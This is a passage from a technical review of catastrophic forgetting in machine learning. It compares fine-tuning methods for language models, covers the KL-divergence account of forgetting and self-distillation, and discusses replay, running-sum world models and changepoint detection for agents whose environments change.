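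Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm. He proposes a network that learns a separate learning rate for every weight, with most rates so small that new examples hardly disturb old knowledge. The network would also keep generating and testing new units, as continual backpropagation does. Sutton hopes to get the two methods working together within the next couple of years. Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, says this would require training a new model from scratch, because the model must learn how to learn along with everything else.

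Separate learning rates can prevent forgetting in some cases where EWC's penalty fails. One is the rotated two-weight example, where the old input is (0.71, 0.71) and the new one is (−0.14, 0.99). If the first weight learns seven times as fast as the second, their effects on the old prediction cancel, and the model fits the new input without forgetting. But if the new input is (0.6, 0.8), both weight updates change the old prediction in the same direction. The first step then changes that prediction whatever positive learning rates are used, even though some weights fit both inputs. Preventing forgetting this way would therefore depend on the network finding features that rarely conflict like this.

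The published evidence for continual backpropagation is about plasticity, so Sutton's claim about forgetting is still a research plan. Replay is closer to a demonstrated cure for forgetting on small problems such as Si and Qin's 18 cognitive tasks, but it needs stored data, which Sutton and Javed want to avoid.

The "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent must keep adjusting its approximations to the part of the world it is in. If so, an agent of fixed size that does this for long enough will have to give up some of what it knew, and a cure for forgetting could at most control what the agent loses.

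## Do large pretrained models still forget?

Large pretrained models still forget when further training changes their weights, but their scores on earlier tasks usually drop by some points rather than to chance. Pretraining protects some abilities better than others, and how much a model forgets can depend more on how it learns a new task than on its size.

### What pretraining changes

Pretraining on a broad collection of text or images gives a network features that suit many later tasks, so a new task requires smaller changes. In the two-weight example, if earlier training on similar inputs had cut the error on b from 0.6 to 0.1, fitting b would have lowered the old prediction by 0.06 instead of 0.36.

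*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites three studies from 2021 to 2024 as evidence that larger models and more pretraining data reduce forgetting. Ramasesh and Dyer, who co-wrote the first of these, had found a year earlier that wider image classifiers trained from scratch forgot almost as much as narrow ones. Shenfeld and colleagues still found a trade-off between chemistry accuracy and general abilities when they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on chemistry questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but all three lost a substantial part of them while reaching high accuracy in chemistry.

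Spare capacity may explain why larger models forget less in some tests. Marek and colleagues found that their heavily pretrained small model had little room left for more Spanish, and that larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. They cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. Replay reduced forgetting more than extra size did.

Knowledge from pretraining also seems to last better than knowledge added later. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test in which an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights, already trained to follow instructions, was trained further on 52 million tokens of chemistry text. The test compared the model's loss on 50,000 of its old instruction examples before and after the chemistry training. Forgetting was smallest on the examples most familiar to the original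 pretrained model.

### How much do language models lose?

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained four chat models on 5,000 invented news passages. The table shows how many points each model lost on four unrelated tests.

| Model | Following instructions | Mathematics | Code | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
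| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion weights | 8.3 | 13.4 | 15.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 14.9 | 25.4 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 17.1 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 10.0 | 7.8 | 9.8 | Gained 6.5 |

The largest losses were in skills the models had acquired mainly in post-training, the stages after pretraining that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Across seven tests, the improvement from post-training correlated with the later loss at 0.83 or more in three models and at 0.56 in Qwen 3. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pretrained state. The gain in the last row fits this, because post-training had lowered Qwen 3's general reasoning score from 56.5% to 47.4%, and training on the news raised it to 53.9%. But post-training had also lowered Qwen 3's score on a harder knowledge test, and the news training lowered that score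 further.

Some of the lost points may reflect spurious forgetting, which brief retraining could reverse. With LoRA, these models usually lost fewer points but also learned less of the news. LoRA isn't a dependable safeguard, though. When Marek and colleagues taught mathematics to a model with 205 million weights, the model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Learning from examples or from rewards

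In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. Training on answers from the current model is called on-policy.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared these methods by training a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a simulated robot on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and looked for the best old-task performance at each level of new-task performance. When the methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. On the language tasks, it left scores on older tests nearly unchanged.

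Chen, Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in *Retaining by Doing* (2026, first released in October 2025). Each pair of numbers below gives the points gained on the new task and the average points lost on other tests, including safety tests.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gained / lost | Reinforcement: gained / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
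| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

### The KL rule

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far a model's answers to the new task have moved from the starting model's answers. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

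KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(y) × log [p₀(y) / p(y)]

where p₀(y) and p(y) are the probabilities that the starting and fine-tuned models give to answer y. Suppose the starting model chooses between two answers with equal probability. If fine-tuning raises the first to 0.9, the divergence is

0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.51

using natural logarithms. Raising the first answer to 0.99 gives 1.61, and the divergence grows without limit as the other answer's probability approaches zero. The order of the models matters, since KL(p ‖ p₀) is only 0.37 and 0.64 in the same cases and can never exceed 0.69.

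The rule would be useful because it needs only inputs from the new task, whereas measuring forgetting directly requires testing everything the model could do before.

To test this thoroughly, Shenfeld and colleagues used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. They trained it on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured its accuracy on clothing. For a digit, any label of the same parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as "0" or "8". The digit task therefore had many equally good solutions, as writing tasks do.

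One supervised version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled even digits 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits 1 or 5. The reinforcement learning version rewarded any label of the right parity. Although the methods forgot different amounts, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL divergence, with an R² of 0.96. The fit was looser in the language models, with an R² of 0.71.

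Shenfeld and colleagues then constructed supervised targets that were always correct but as close as possible to the starting model's predictions. Suppose the starting model gives an image of a 4 a probability of 30% for "0", 50% for "4" and 20% for odd digits. The closest fully correct targets drop the odd digits and keep the ratio between the other two, which gives 37.5% for "0" and 62.5% for "4". Supervised training on such targets forgot even less than reinforcement learning, so the advantage of reinforcement learning did not depend on using rewards.

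Geometric drift was a weaker predictor in the digit experiment. The distance that features moved had an R² of at most 0.55, and weight changes scaled by Fisher information, the quantity EWC penalizes, reached 0.58.

The KL rule can't hold for every training method. In the two-weight example, naive training and EWC both move the prediction for b from 0.6 to 0. If each prediction has Gaussian noise with variance 1, the KL divergence on the new task is 0.18 in both cases. Yet the prediction for a falls to 0.64 with naive training and ends at 1 with EWC. The rule is a pattern among common ways of fine-tuning, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't have a mechanism that explains it.

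They do have an explanation for why reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model. Training can reward only answers that the model already sometimes produces, and it raises the probability of each successful answer in proportion to its current value. In a simplified setting with rewards of 0 or 1, they prove that this process reaches the successful solution closest to the starting model. The proof relies on assumptions about the set of possible models, and neural networks generally don't satisfy them.

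### The rival account: peaks that move or stretch

Chen and colleagues credit the use of the model's own answers and the objective that goes with it. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes KL(target ‖ model), which heavily penalizes the model for giving low probability to any answer that is likely under the target distribution. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model minimizes KL(model ‖ target), which penalizes the model for giving answers that are unlikely under the target. Both divergences compare the model with its target, whereas the KL rule compares it with its starting point.

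Researchers call minimizing KL(model ‖ target) mode-seeking because a model can do well by concentrating on one peak, or mode, of the target. Of the two objectives, this one would seem more likely to make a model abandon old knowledge. Chen and colleagues use bell curves on a line to show when it does. Their target has a large peak at −3 for old knowledge and a smaller one at 3.5 for the new task. They measure learning and forgetting by how much the model's curve overlaps each peak, on a scale from 0 to 1, and train until the overlap with the new peak has risen by 0.9.

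A model with only one peak must move or stretch that peak to reach the new task. In this case, reinforcement learning forgets slightly more than supervised training: its mode-seeking objective loses 0.70 of the old overlap, while the supervised objective, which stretches the peak, loses 0.64.

The result reverses when the model starts with one peak at −3.5 and another at 0.5. Supervised training stretches the second peak and draws probability away from the first, losing 0.12 of the old overlap. Mode-seeking training moves the second peak to 3.5 and leaves the first largely intact. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble this case because they already have many modes. But when they placed the new target further from the model's second peak, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too.

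Experiments on language models support the view that training on fresh answers limits forgetting. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference in most cases. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that does not compare each answer's reward with those of other answers, also forgot little. Supervised training on correct answers from the starting model caused severe forgetting, but having the current model generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of it. This takes much less computation than generating new answers at every step.

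### Can experiments separate the two accounts?

Both accounts predict that models trained on-policy will usually forget less. If KL divergence from the starting model determines forgetting, two models with equal divergence should forget equally, regardless of where their training answers came from. If the source of the answers matters in itself, the on-policy model should still forget less. A decisive experiment would match models on new-task accuracy and KL divergence, and vary only the source of the answers.

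The constructed digit labels come close to this and support the KL rule, but only in a toy problem. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It compares two language models that had drifted equally far, one after supervised training and one after learning from a teacher's corrections to its own answers. The supervised model retained 83% of its earlier performance, and the corrected model retained 95%. The experiment was small, and it measured drift with maximum mean discrepancy, a different way to compare sets of samples, so it doesn't directly refute a rule about KL.

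The bell-curve example changes both the source of the answers and the objective. In a second useful experiment, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*) varied them separately. They trained Llama models with a billion weights to match the word probabilities of specialized teachers with 8 billion. They took the answers from either the teacher or the student, and tested each source with both directions of KL divergence and two learning rates.

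Learning rate had by far the largest effect. At the lower rate, average scores on seven other tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, regardless of where the answers came from. In a finer comparison on an arithmetic task, training on the teacher's answers caused slightly less forgetting than on-policy training in nearly every matched pair. With the supervised direction of KL, the lower rate avoided most forgetting and barely reduced new-task accuracy.

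This result counts against the idea that on-policy answers are enough to protect old knowledge. It doesn't contradict the KL rule, since a higher learning rate may move the model further from its starting point. Distillation also gives the student a target for every word, so the result may not apply to training on rewards.

Two other studies found exceptions to the KL rule in language models. Chen and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. In their tests, a Llama model with a billion weights lost 34.6 points on general knowledge after training on the starting model's answers, at a divergence of 39.3. Training on a larger model's answers produced a higher divergence, 48.4, but a smaller drop, 28.9 points. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to −0.55 depending on the model, the new text and the test. Each of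 those correlations rests on just six models, so they are weak evidence against the rule, but they also give it little support.

Some of the difference may come from what the answers contain besides the right solution. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analysed a simple classifier trained on supervised answers that are all correct but also have a particular style. Fitting that style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers to older questions. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights after training on science questions. It found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the attention heads' earlier function but learned the new task more slowly.

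Models can also forget during reinforcement learning. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports catastrophic forgetting in models that handle both images and text when they learn several tasks in sequence. *CFA* (2026) found much less forgetting in text-only models. One Qwen model refused 98.3% of harmful requests both before and after reinforcement learning on school mathematics. But *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) shows that a language model can lose solutions it had already found even when its set of training questions stays the same, because the answers it learns from change as the model changes. Replaying the model's past successes reduced these losses.

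### A model as its own teacher

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which many tasks lack. Self-distillation instead uses the model's ability to learn from text in its prompt. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), one copy of the model, the teacher, receives a question and an expert's answer. Another copy, the student, receives only the question and writes its own answer. At each word of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

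The teacher's answers stay fairly close to the model's usual behaviour. On a tool-use task, their KL divergence from the starting model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the expert answers. With this teacher, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights learned chemistry, tool use and medical reasoning in turn without losing the earlier skills. With ordinary fine-tuning, it lost each skill once training moved to the next.

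How well the method works depends on how well the model learns from its prompt. On chemistry, it scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion weights, but 4 points higher at 7 billion and 7 points higher at 14 billion. Training took about four times as long. The student also sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", which make sense only for the teacher.

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with a similar method can forget badly. The teacher in this method is given feedback on the student's answers. The student learned mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With a fixed teacher, its mathematics score first rose from 32.7% to 56.4%, above the 44.7% reached with reinforcement learning. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4% and its tool use score to 9.9%, compared with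 48.9% for tool use before any training. When the teacher changed along with the student, the model collapsed during the sequence. The model trained with reinforcement learning ended above its starting score in every category.

Wang and colleagues suggest that training with a target for every word reinforces the teacher's mistakes and formatting habits as often as its useful knowledge. When they trained on single tasks, scores fell most on tests moderately different from the training data and mostly improved on very similar and very different tests. This pattern resembles the hump in the two-weight example.

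Self-distillation can also work without the model's own answers. Padmanabhan and colleagues split each document at several points. The teacher predicts the next sentence after reading everything before it, and the student learns to make the same predictions without that context, so it has to store the missing information in its weights. They chose learning rates that limited drops in scores on instructions, mathematics and code to about 5 points each. Under that limit, the Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights scored 44.2% on questions about the invented news, compared with 36.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 15.5% before training.

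### Keeping new information outside the weights

The surest way to keep a model from forgetting what its weights encode is to leave them unchanged. A system can put new information in the model's prompt, or keep it in an external store and retrieve the relevant passage for each question. Once the passage is removed from the prompt, the model predicts exactly what it did before. The system can also correct or delete a stored passage without training.

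Shenfeld and colleagues compared retrieval and training as ways to give a model facts about natural disasters in 2025, which were too recent for it to know. The articles about these disasters totaled about 200,000 tokens, too many to fit in the model's prompt, so the retrieval system supplied the one correct article for each question. Indirect questions did not name the event but required the model to use facts about it.

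| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of the correct article | 91% | 100% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |

Retrieval did best and changed no weights, but a real system has to find the right article itself and will sometimes fail. It also has to process the retrieved text again for every question. Sparse memory finetuning avoids this repeated processing by writing facts into a few slots inside the model, but it risks some forgetting.

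Storing facts doesn't replace learning a general rule. In the two-weight example, the system could keep the weights at (1, 0) and store the answer 0 for b = (0.6, 0.8), which would make it right about both a and b. But for a new input (0.5, 0.8), which has no stored answer, the old weights predict 0.5, while the joint solution (1, −0.75) gives the correct answer, −0.1. A language model can do better than this because it can often generalize from examples in its prompt. How well it generalizes still depends on abilities in its weights, and improving those requires training.

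## What if the world being predicted has itself changed?

A model of a changing environment may need to unlearn some old answers, as the rent model did after the railway station opened. This applies to forecasters, which predict later values of a series such as electricity demand, and to world models, which predict what happens after an action, such as where a robot's leg will be after a motor turns. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, count a drop in performance as lost stability only if the damaged ability is still useful or may be needed again.

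The two-weight model can serve as a world model, where x describes a situation and an action, and w · x predicts the result. In the original example, the data move from a to b but the same laws hold, so the correct weights stay at (1, −0.75) and the model should keep predicting 1 for a. If a motor wears out and the correct result for a falls permanently to 0.2, the model should replace its old prediction. If the correct result alternates between 1 and 0.2 as a robot picks up and puts down a load, the model should store both results and infer which one applies.

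### The same laws in a new region

A world model can fail in a new region even when it hasn't forgotten anything. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained two kinds of world model in one room of a simulated four-room building and tested them in the other rooms without further training. Actions worked the same way everywhere. Prediction errors grew in the other rooms when the input gave the agent's direction and its position in the building, especially at positions far outside the training range. Errors stayed much more stable when the input gave distances to nearby obstacles instead. Part of the difference came from the rooms' layouts, because a position alone doesn't show where unfamiliar walls are.

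Further training in the new region can then damage knowledge that is still valid. In *Foundation vs. Specialized Models*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) trained forecasters one after another on four daily series of French electricity data: residential consumption, solar production, one household's consumption and wind production. Each model used 256 days of data to predict the next 128. The table shows the error on residential consumption, scaled by the variation in the input data. The last column shows results for dark experience replay, which here stores old inputs with the model's own forecasts.

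| Model | Just after learning it | After three more series | After three more, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMformer, 100,000 weights | 1.66 | 2.69 | 1.75 |
| Chronos-2 small, 28 million | 1.87 | 2.82 | 1.79 |
| Chronos-2, 120 million | 1.83 | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| TimesFM 2.0, 500 million | 1.82 | 2.47 | 1.65 |

The two largest models, both pretrained on many other series, forgot less than the small SAMformer, which was trained from scratch. Replay removed most of this advantage. With replay, the final error averaged over all four series was 1.47 for SAMformer and between 1.43 and 1.44 for the pretrained models.

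### Keeping the video but losing the actions

Forgetting can affect one part of a world model much more than another. A world action model predicts both what a robot's cameras will show and which actions will bring that about. In *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one on ten simulated tasks in sequence and tested the two abilities separately. One test gave the model real video of an old task and ran its predicted actions in a simulator. The other gave it real actions and compared its predicted video with the real frames.

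Under naive sequential training, the model's score for inferring actions fell to 8% of its original value after training on one more task and never recovered. Its score for predicting video stayed at 78%. The final model could still generate a fluent video of the first task, but the actions it generated didn't accomplish it. The model started from a pretrained video generator, so this may be another case where knowledge from pretraining outlasts knowledge added later.

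The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the action score is a success rate and the video score is logarithmic. For example, a drop from 25 to 19.5 decibels keeps 78% of the video score, but the squared error becomes about 3.5 times as large.

Because the model could still produce convincing videos, Fang and colleagues used it to generate its own replay data. After each task, they gave the model only the task's instruction and had it generate 40 complete attempts, each with video and actions. In these attempts, the model's actions gradually stopped matching its video. It also failed to detect when it had finished the task, so it kept moving the robot aimlessly.

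A separate vision-language model corrected the first fault by finding the point of completion and cutting off the rest. To correct the second, Fang and colleagues ran the generated actions in a simulator containing only the robot and compared the robot's motion there with its motion in the generated video. They kept the 20 best-matching attempts and mixed them into later training.

The table shows averages over four sequences of ten tasks. Forgetting is the average drop in success, in percentage points.

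| Training | Final success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 12.5% | 80.2 |
| EWC | 13.3% | 78.6 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 14.9% | 77.4 |
| Replay of uncorrected attempts | 70.4% | 16.5 |
| Replay of corrected attempts | 92.7% | 2.3 |
| Replay of real demonstrations | 94.6% | 0.1 |

The corrected attempts worked nearly as well as real demonstrations, although the gap was 5.2 points on the sequence with the longest tasks. A real robot that learned to make five kinds of sandwich completed, on average, 28.5% of the steps at the end with naive training, 89.5% with corrected attempts and 91.8% with real demonstrations. The method still needs some human data, since a person has to mark the completion point in one generated attempt per task. It also replays the world as it was when the model learned the task, so it is suitable only while the same physics applies.

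### Running sums instead of gradient steps

A linear model can remember everything it needs from old data without storing or generating examples. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, use a fixed random transformation to turn each state and action into a long list of features φ. A weighted sum of these features predicts y, the change in the state. The best weights for all the data so far depend on only two running sums:

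A = Σ φφᵀ and B = Σ φy

w = (A + I/λ)⁻¹ B

The small term I/λ, where I is the identity matrix, ensures a unique solution even when the model has seen little data.

In the two-weight example, the features are the inputs themselves. The old example a = (1, 0), with target 1, adds [[1, 0], [0, 0]] to A and (1, 0) to B. The new example b = (0.6, 0.8), with target 0, adds [[0.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]] to A and nothing to B. The stored sums are then

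A = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]] and B = (1, 0)

Without the small term, solving for the weights gives exactly (1, −0.75), the joint solution. With 1/λ = 0.01, the result is about (0.985, −0.727). The order of the examples doesn't matter because it doesn't affect the sums. In this model, A is the full Fisher matrix multiplied by the number of examples. The method therefore keeps the off-diagonal entries that EWC discards, and also works in the rotated example.

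The sums take up the same space however much data arrives, but A has an entry for every pair of features, so 10,000 features require 100 million numbers. To limit the computation in each update, Liu and colleagues make only a few features active for any input and recalculate only the weights of those features.

They prove a bound on this less demanding method's regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. Regret grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of steps, so the average extra loss per step shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes, among other things, that the features of new inputs come ever closer to the average of those already seen. If the features suddenly moved to a new region, that would seem to violate this assumption, so the guarantee may not apply when forgetting is usually worst.

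The method still worked in a test of this kind. A simulated robot arm learned six tasks, such as opening a door and pressing a button, at different places in one shared world. It planned its actions using the world model and a reward function supplied for each task. At the end, it averaged 72.9% success over all six tasks. Deep world models reached 73.1% when trained on all past data, 61.8% with a limited replay buffer, 40.0% with synaptic intelligence and 24.9% with naive training.

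Fixed features can't drift or improve. If the random transformation doesn't separate two situations that matter, later training can't correct it, so the method needs a very large number of features. The method also assumes that the world follows the same laws throughout. Suppose the model has been trained on 100 observations of input a with target 1, and the correct target then drops to 0.2. After 100 observations with the new target, the model predicts 0.6. After 900, it still predicts 0.28, because the old observations remain in the sums.

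### When old data become wrong

Replay has the same problem after a permanent change. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) describes how outdated data in a large buffer interfere with new learning, while a model with a small buffer forgets parts of the environment that it hasn't visited recently. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes discarding old data only from the part of the environment that has changed.

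Outdated data can still be useful if the change is small. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an estimate of a single quantity that has changed by an amount M. If the estimate gives weight β to the average of the old observations and 1 − β to the average of the new ones, its expected squared error is

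β²M² + β²σ²/n_old + (1 − β)²σ²/n_new

where σ² is the noise in each observation and n_old and n_new are the numbers of observations. The first term is the error due to outdated data, and the other two come from noise. The table works this out for σ = 1 with 1,000 old observations and 10 new ones.

| Size of change, M | Error using all data equally | Error using new data only | Best weight on old data |
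|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.089 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Yang and colleagues tested the same trade-off on a simulated two-legged walker controlled by DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its behaviour inside it. They compared replay from the full history, from only the latest 10,000 steps, and from a mixture designed to keep experience diverse. The table shows the average return (total reward per episode) over the 90,000 frames after the change, in five runs.

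| Change | Full history | Latest steps | Diverse mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor permanently disabled | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Half strength, on and off | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| None | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Discarding old data helped after both permanent changes but hurt when the original conditions kept returning. After the motors weakened, keeping a random sample of 10,000 steps from the whole history did worse than keeping all of it, so the benefit came from using recent data, not from having a smaller buffer. The size of the change also mattered. Keeping only recent data raised the return by 68 when the motors fell to 50% of their strength, but lowered it by 154 when they fell to 60%.

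The diverse mixture did well in all three changing conditions, which suggests an agent need not always discard its old data. But after permanent damage to a second simulated body, the mixture helped less than recent data alone. With a different learning algorithm, discarding old data after damage made no clear difference.

### Detecting the change and clearing the buffer

An agent can't clear its buffer at the right time unless it notices the change. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) uses the world model's own prediction loss as the signal. At each reading, z is the number of standard deviations by which the loss exceeds its recent average. The detector updates a running total,

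S ← max(0, S + z − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when S passes 8. If z jumps to 3, the total grows by 2.5 per reading and passes the threshold at the fourth. The recent average follows slow changes in the loss, so ordinary learning shouldn't set off the alarm.

After an alarm, the agent cuts its buffer from about 150,000 steps to the latest 10,000, and new experience soon replaces the remaining old data. It keeps all its weights, including the encoder, which turns observations into features. Yang argues that a sudden change in physics changes how states follow one another but not how observations correspond to them, so the old representation should still be useful.

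Yang tested this on the same walker with two changes, doubled gravity and halved motor strength. The alternatives were to keep training on the full buffer or to restart the part of the world model that predicts the next state. The table shows average return in three runs.

| Change | Response | First 30,000 frames | Next 60,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled gravity | Keep all data | 268 | 256 |
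| Doubled gravity | Restart the predictor | 171 | 441 |
| Doubled gravity | Discard old data | 323 | 459 |
| Halved motor strength | Keep all data | 172 | 173 |
| Halved motor strength | Restart the predictor | 183 | 440 |
| Halved motor strength | Discard old data | 278 | 467 |

Discarding the data led to a faster recovery than restarting the predictor, but both later reached about the same return, only about half of the roughly 900 before the change. With the full buffer, the agent didn't recover at all within 90,000 frames.

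In these comparisons, Yang triggered each response at the known moment of change. When the detector triggered the response to doubled gravity instead, it did so 200 to 1,000 frames after the change in all three runs, with no earlier false alarms, and the agent recovered just as well. All the runs started from the same trained agent, so they are weak evidence of how the method would work with other agents. When gravity rose by only half, the agent with the full buffer returned to about 900, while the one that discarded its data levelled off at about 716.

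### When old conditions return

If conditions alternate, a single predictor with no information about which one applies can only learn a compromise between them. Trained equally on both answers for a, the two-weight model would predict 0.6, which is wrong whether or not the robot is carrying a load. Keeping two sets of weights avoids this, as long as the system can select the right set.

*Continuous Evolution Pool* (Zhan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this for forecasting by keeping a pool of forecasters, each labeled with the mean and standard deviation of the data it has handled. New data go to the forecaster with the closest label. If none is close enough, the system copies the nearest forecaster and trains the copy. It removes forecasters that stay idle too long. On datasets where old conditions clearly recur, this cut forecasting error by up to 24% compared with earlier methods, without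 storing past data. But two conditions with the same mean and standard deviation can need different forecasts, and the system can't use these labels to tell them apart.

*SE-JEPA* (Lin, Tu and colleagues, 2026) chooses by prediction error instead. Its world model predicts the features of the next camera image and uses these predictions to plan how to push objects into place. During each attempt, a temporary copy of the model adapts to what happens. The system then discards those changes but keeps the recorded movements. It groups movements that one predictor can fit and trains a separate predictor for each group. A frozen encoder produces the features for this long-term training, so stored features don't drift as the predictors learn.

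At the start of a new attempt, the system compares the predictors' errors on the first few movements and uses the one with the lowest error. A new predictor becomes available only after it has averaged at least 10% less error than the original model on its last three recordings, with the error measured before it trains on them.

SE-JEPA's success rate rose from 65.3% to 75.5% over five rounds of 14 recurring conditions, which included different object shapes and visual changes. Each round reused the same starting positions and goals, so some of this gain could be specific to them. But in separate tests on new goals, SE-JEPA scored 15 to 19 points higher on unfamiliar shapes and visual changes than a method that adapted during each attempt and then reset.

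Carrying the temporary weight changes forward instead reduced success on 100 goals from 62% to 48%. In another test, where the system practised repeatedly with one unfamiliar shape, SE-JEPA raised success on that shape from 47.3% to 76.7% and left average success on six other shapes almost unchanged, at about 82%. With weight changes carried forward, success was 38.0% on the practised shape and 33.8% on the others. The separate predictors protect old knowledge much as separate parts of a network do, but storage grows with experience, and the researchers have yet to test compressed replay for longer use.

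Past changes can also help predict future ones if they follow a pattern. In *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models*, Sun (2026) simulated a ball rolling through a maze whose gates opened and closed between visits. When the state of one gate matched the next with 90% probability, a memory of this relation raised prediction accuracy over 64 visits from 56% to 90%, the highest possible. The memory worked equally well at a location left out of training. When the gates changed independently, accuracy stayed at 50% no matter how many visits the memory covered.

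### Telling the three cases apart

A rise in prediction error shows that something is different, but not what to do with the old knowledge. The agent may have entered a new room, a motor may have failed, or a familiar load may have returned. Noise can also raise the error briefly. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026) describes a forecasting system that avoids reacting to such noise by updating a model only when its recent errors give persistent evidence of drift.

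Yang and colleagues tried to use a robot's own movements to decide whether to discard old data. They estimated how strongly each joint responded to its motor, then used this to estimate how large the change was and how consistently older data were less relevant than newer data. Their rule discarded old data only if both of these estimates were high enough. It detected a permanent halving of motor strength within one episode in all five runs, but made the right decision about the old data in only three. It chose the better option in 19 of 24 recorded histories.

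This test was easier than a real decision because the rule could use each complete history, and its thresholds came from the same simulated walker. A robot in use has only past data. The first time a load changes how its joints respond, nothing in that data shows whether the change is permanent.
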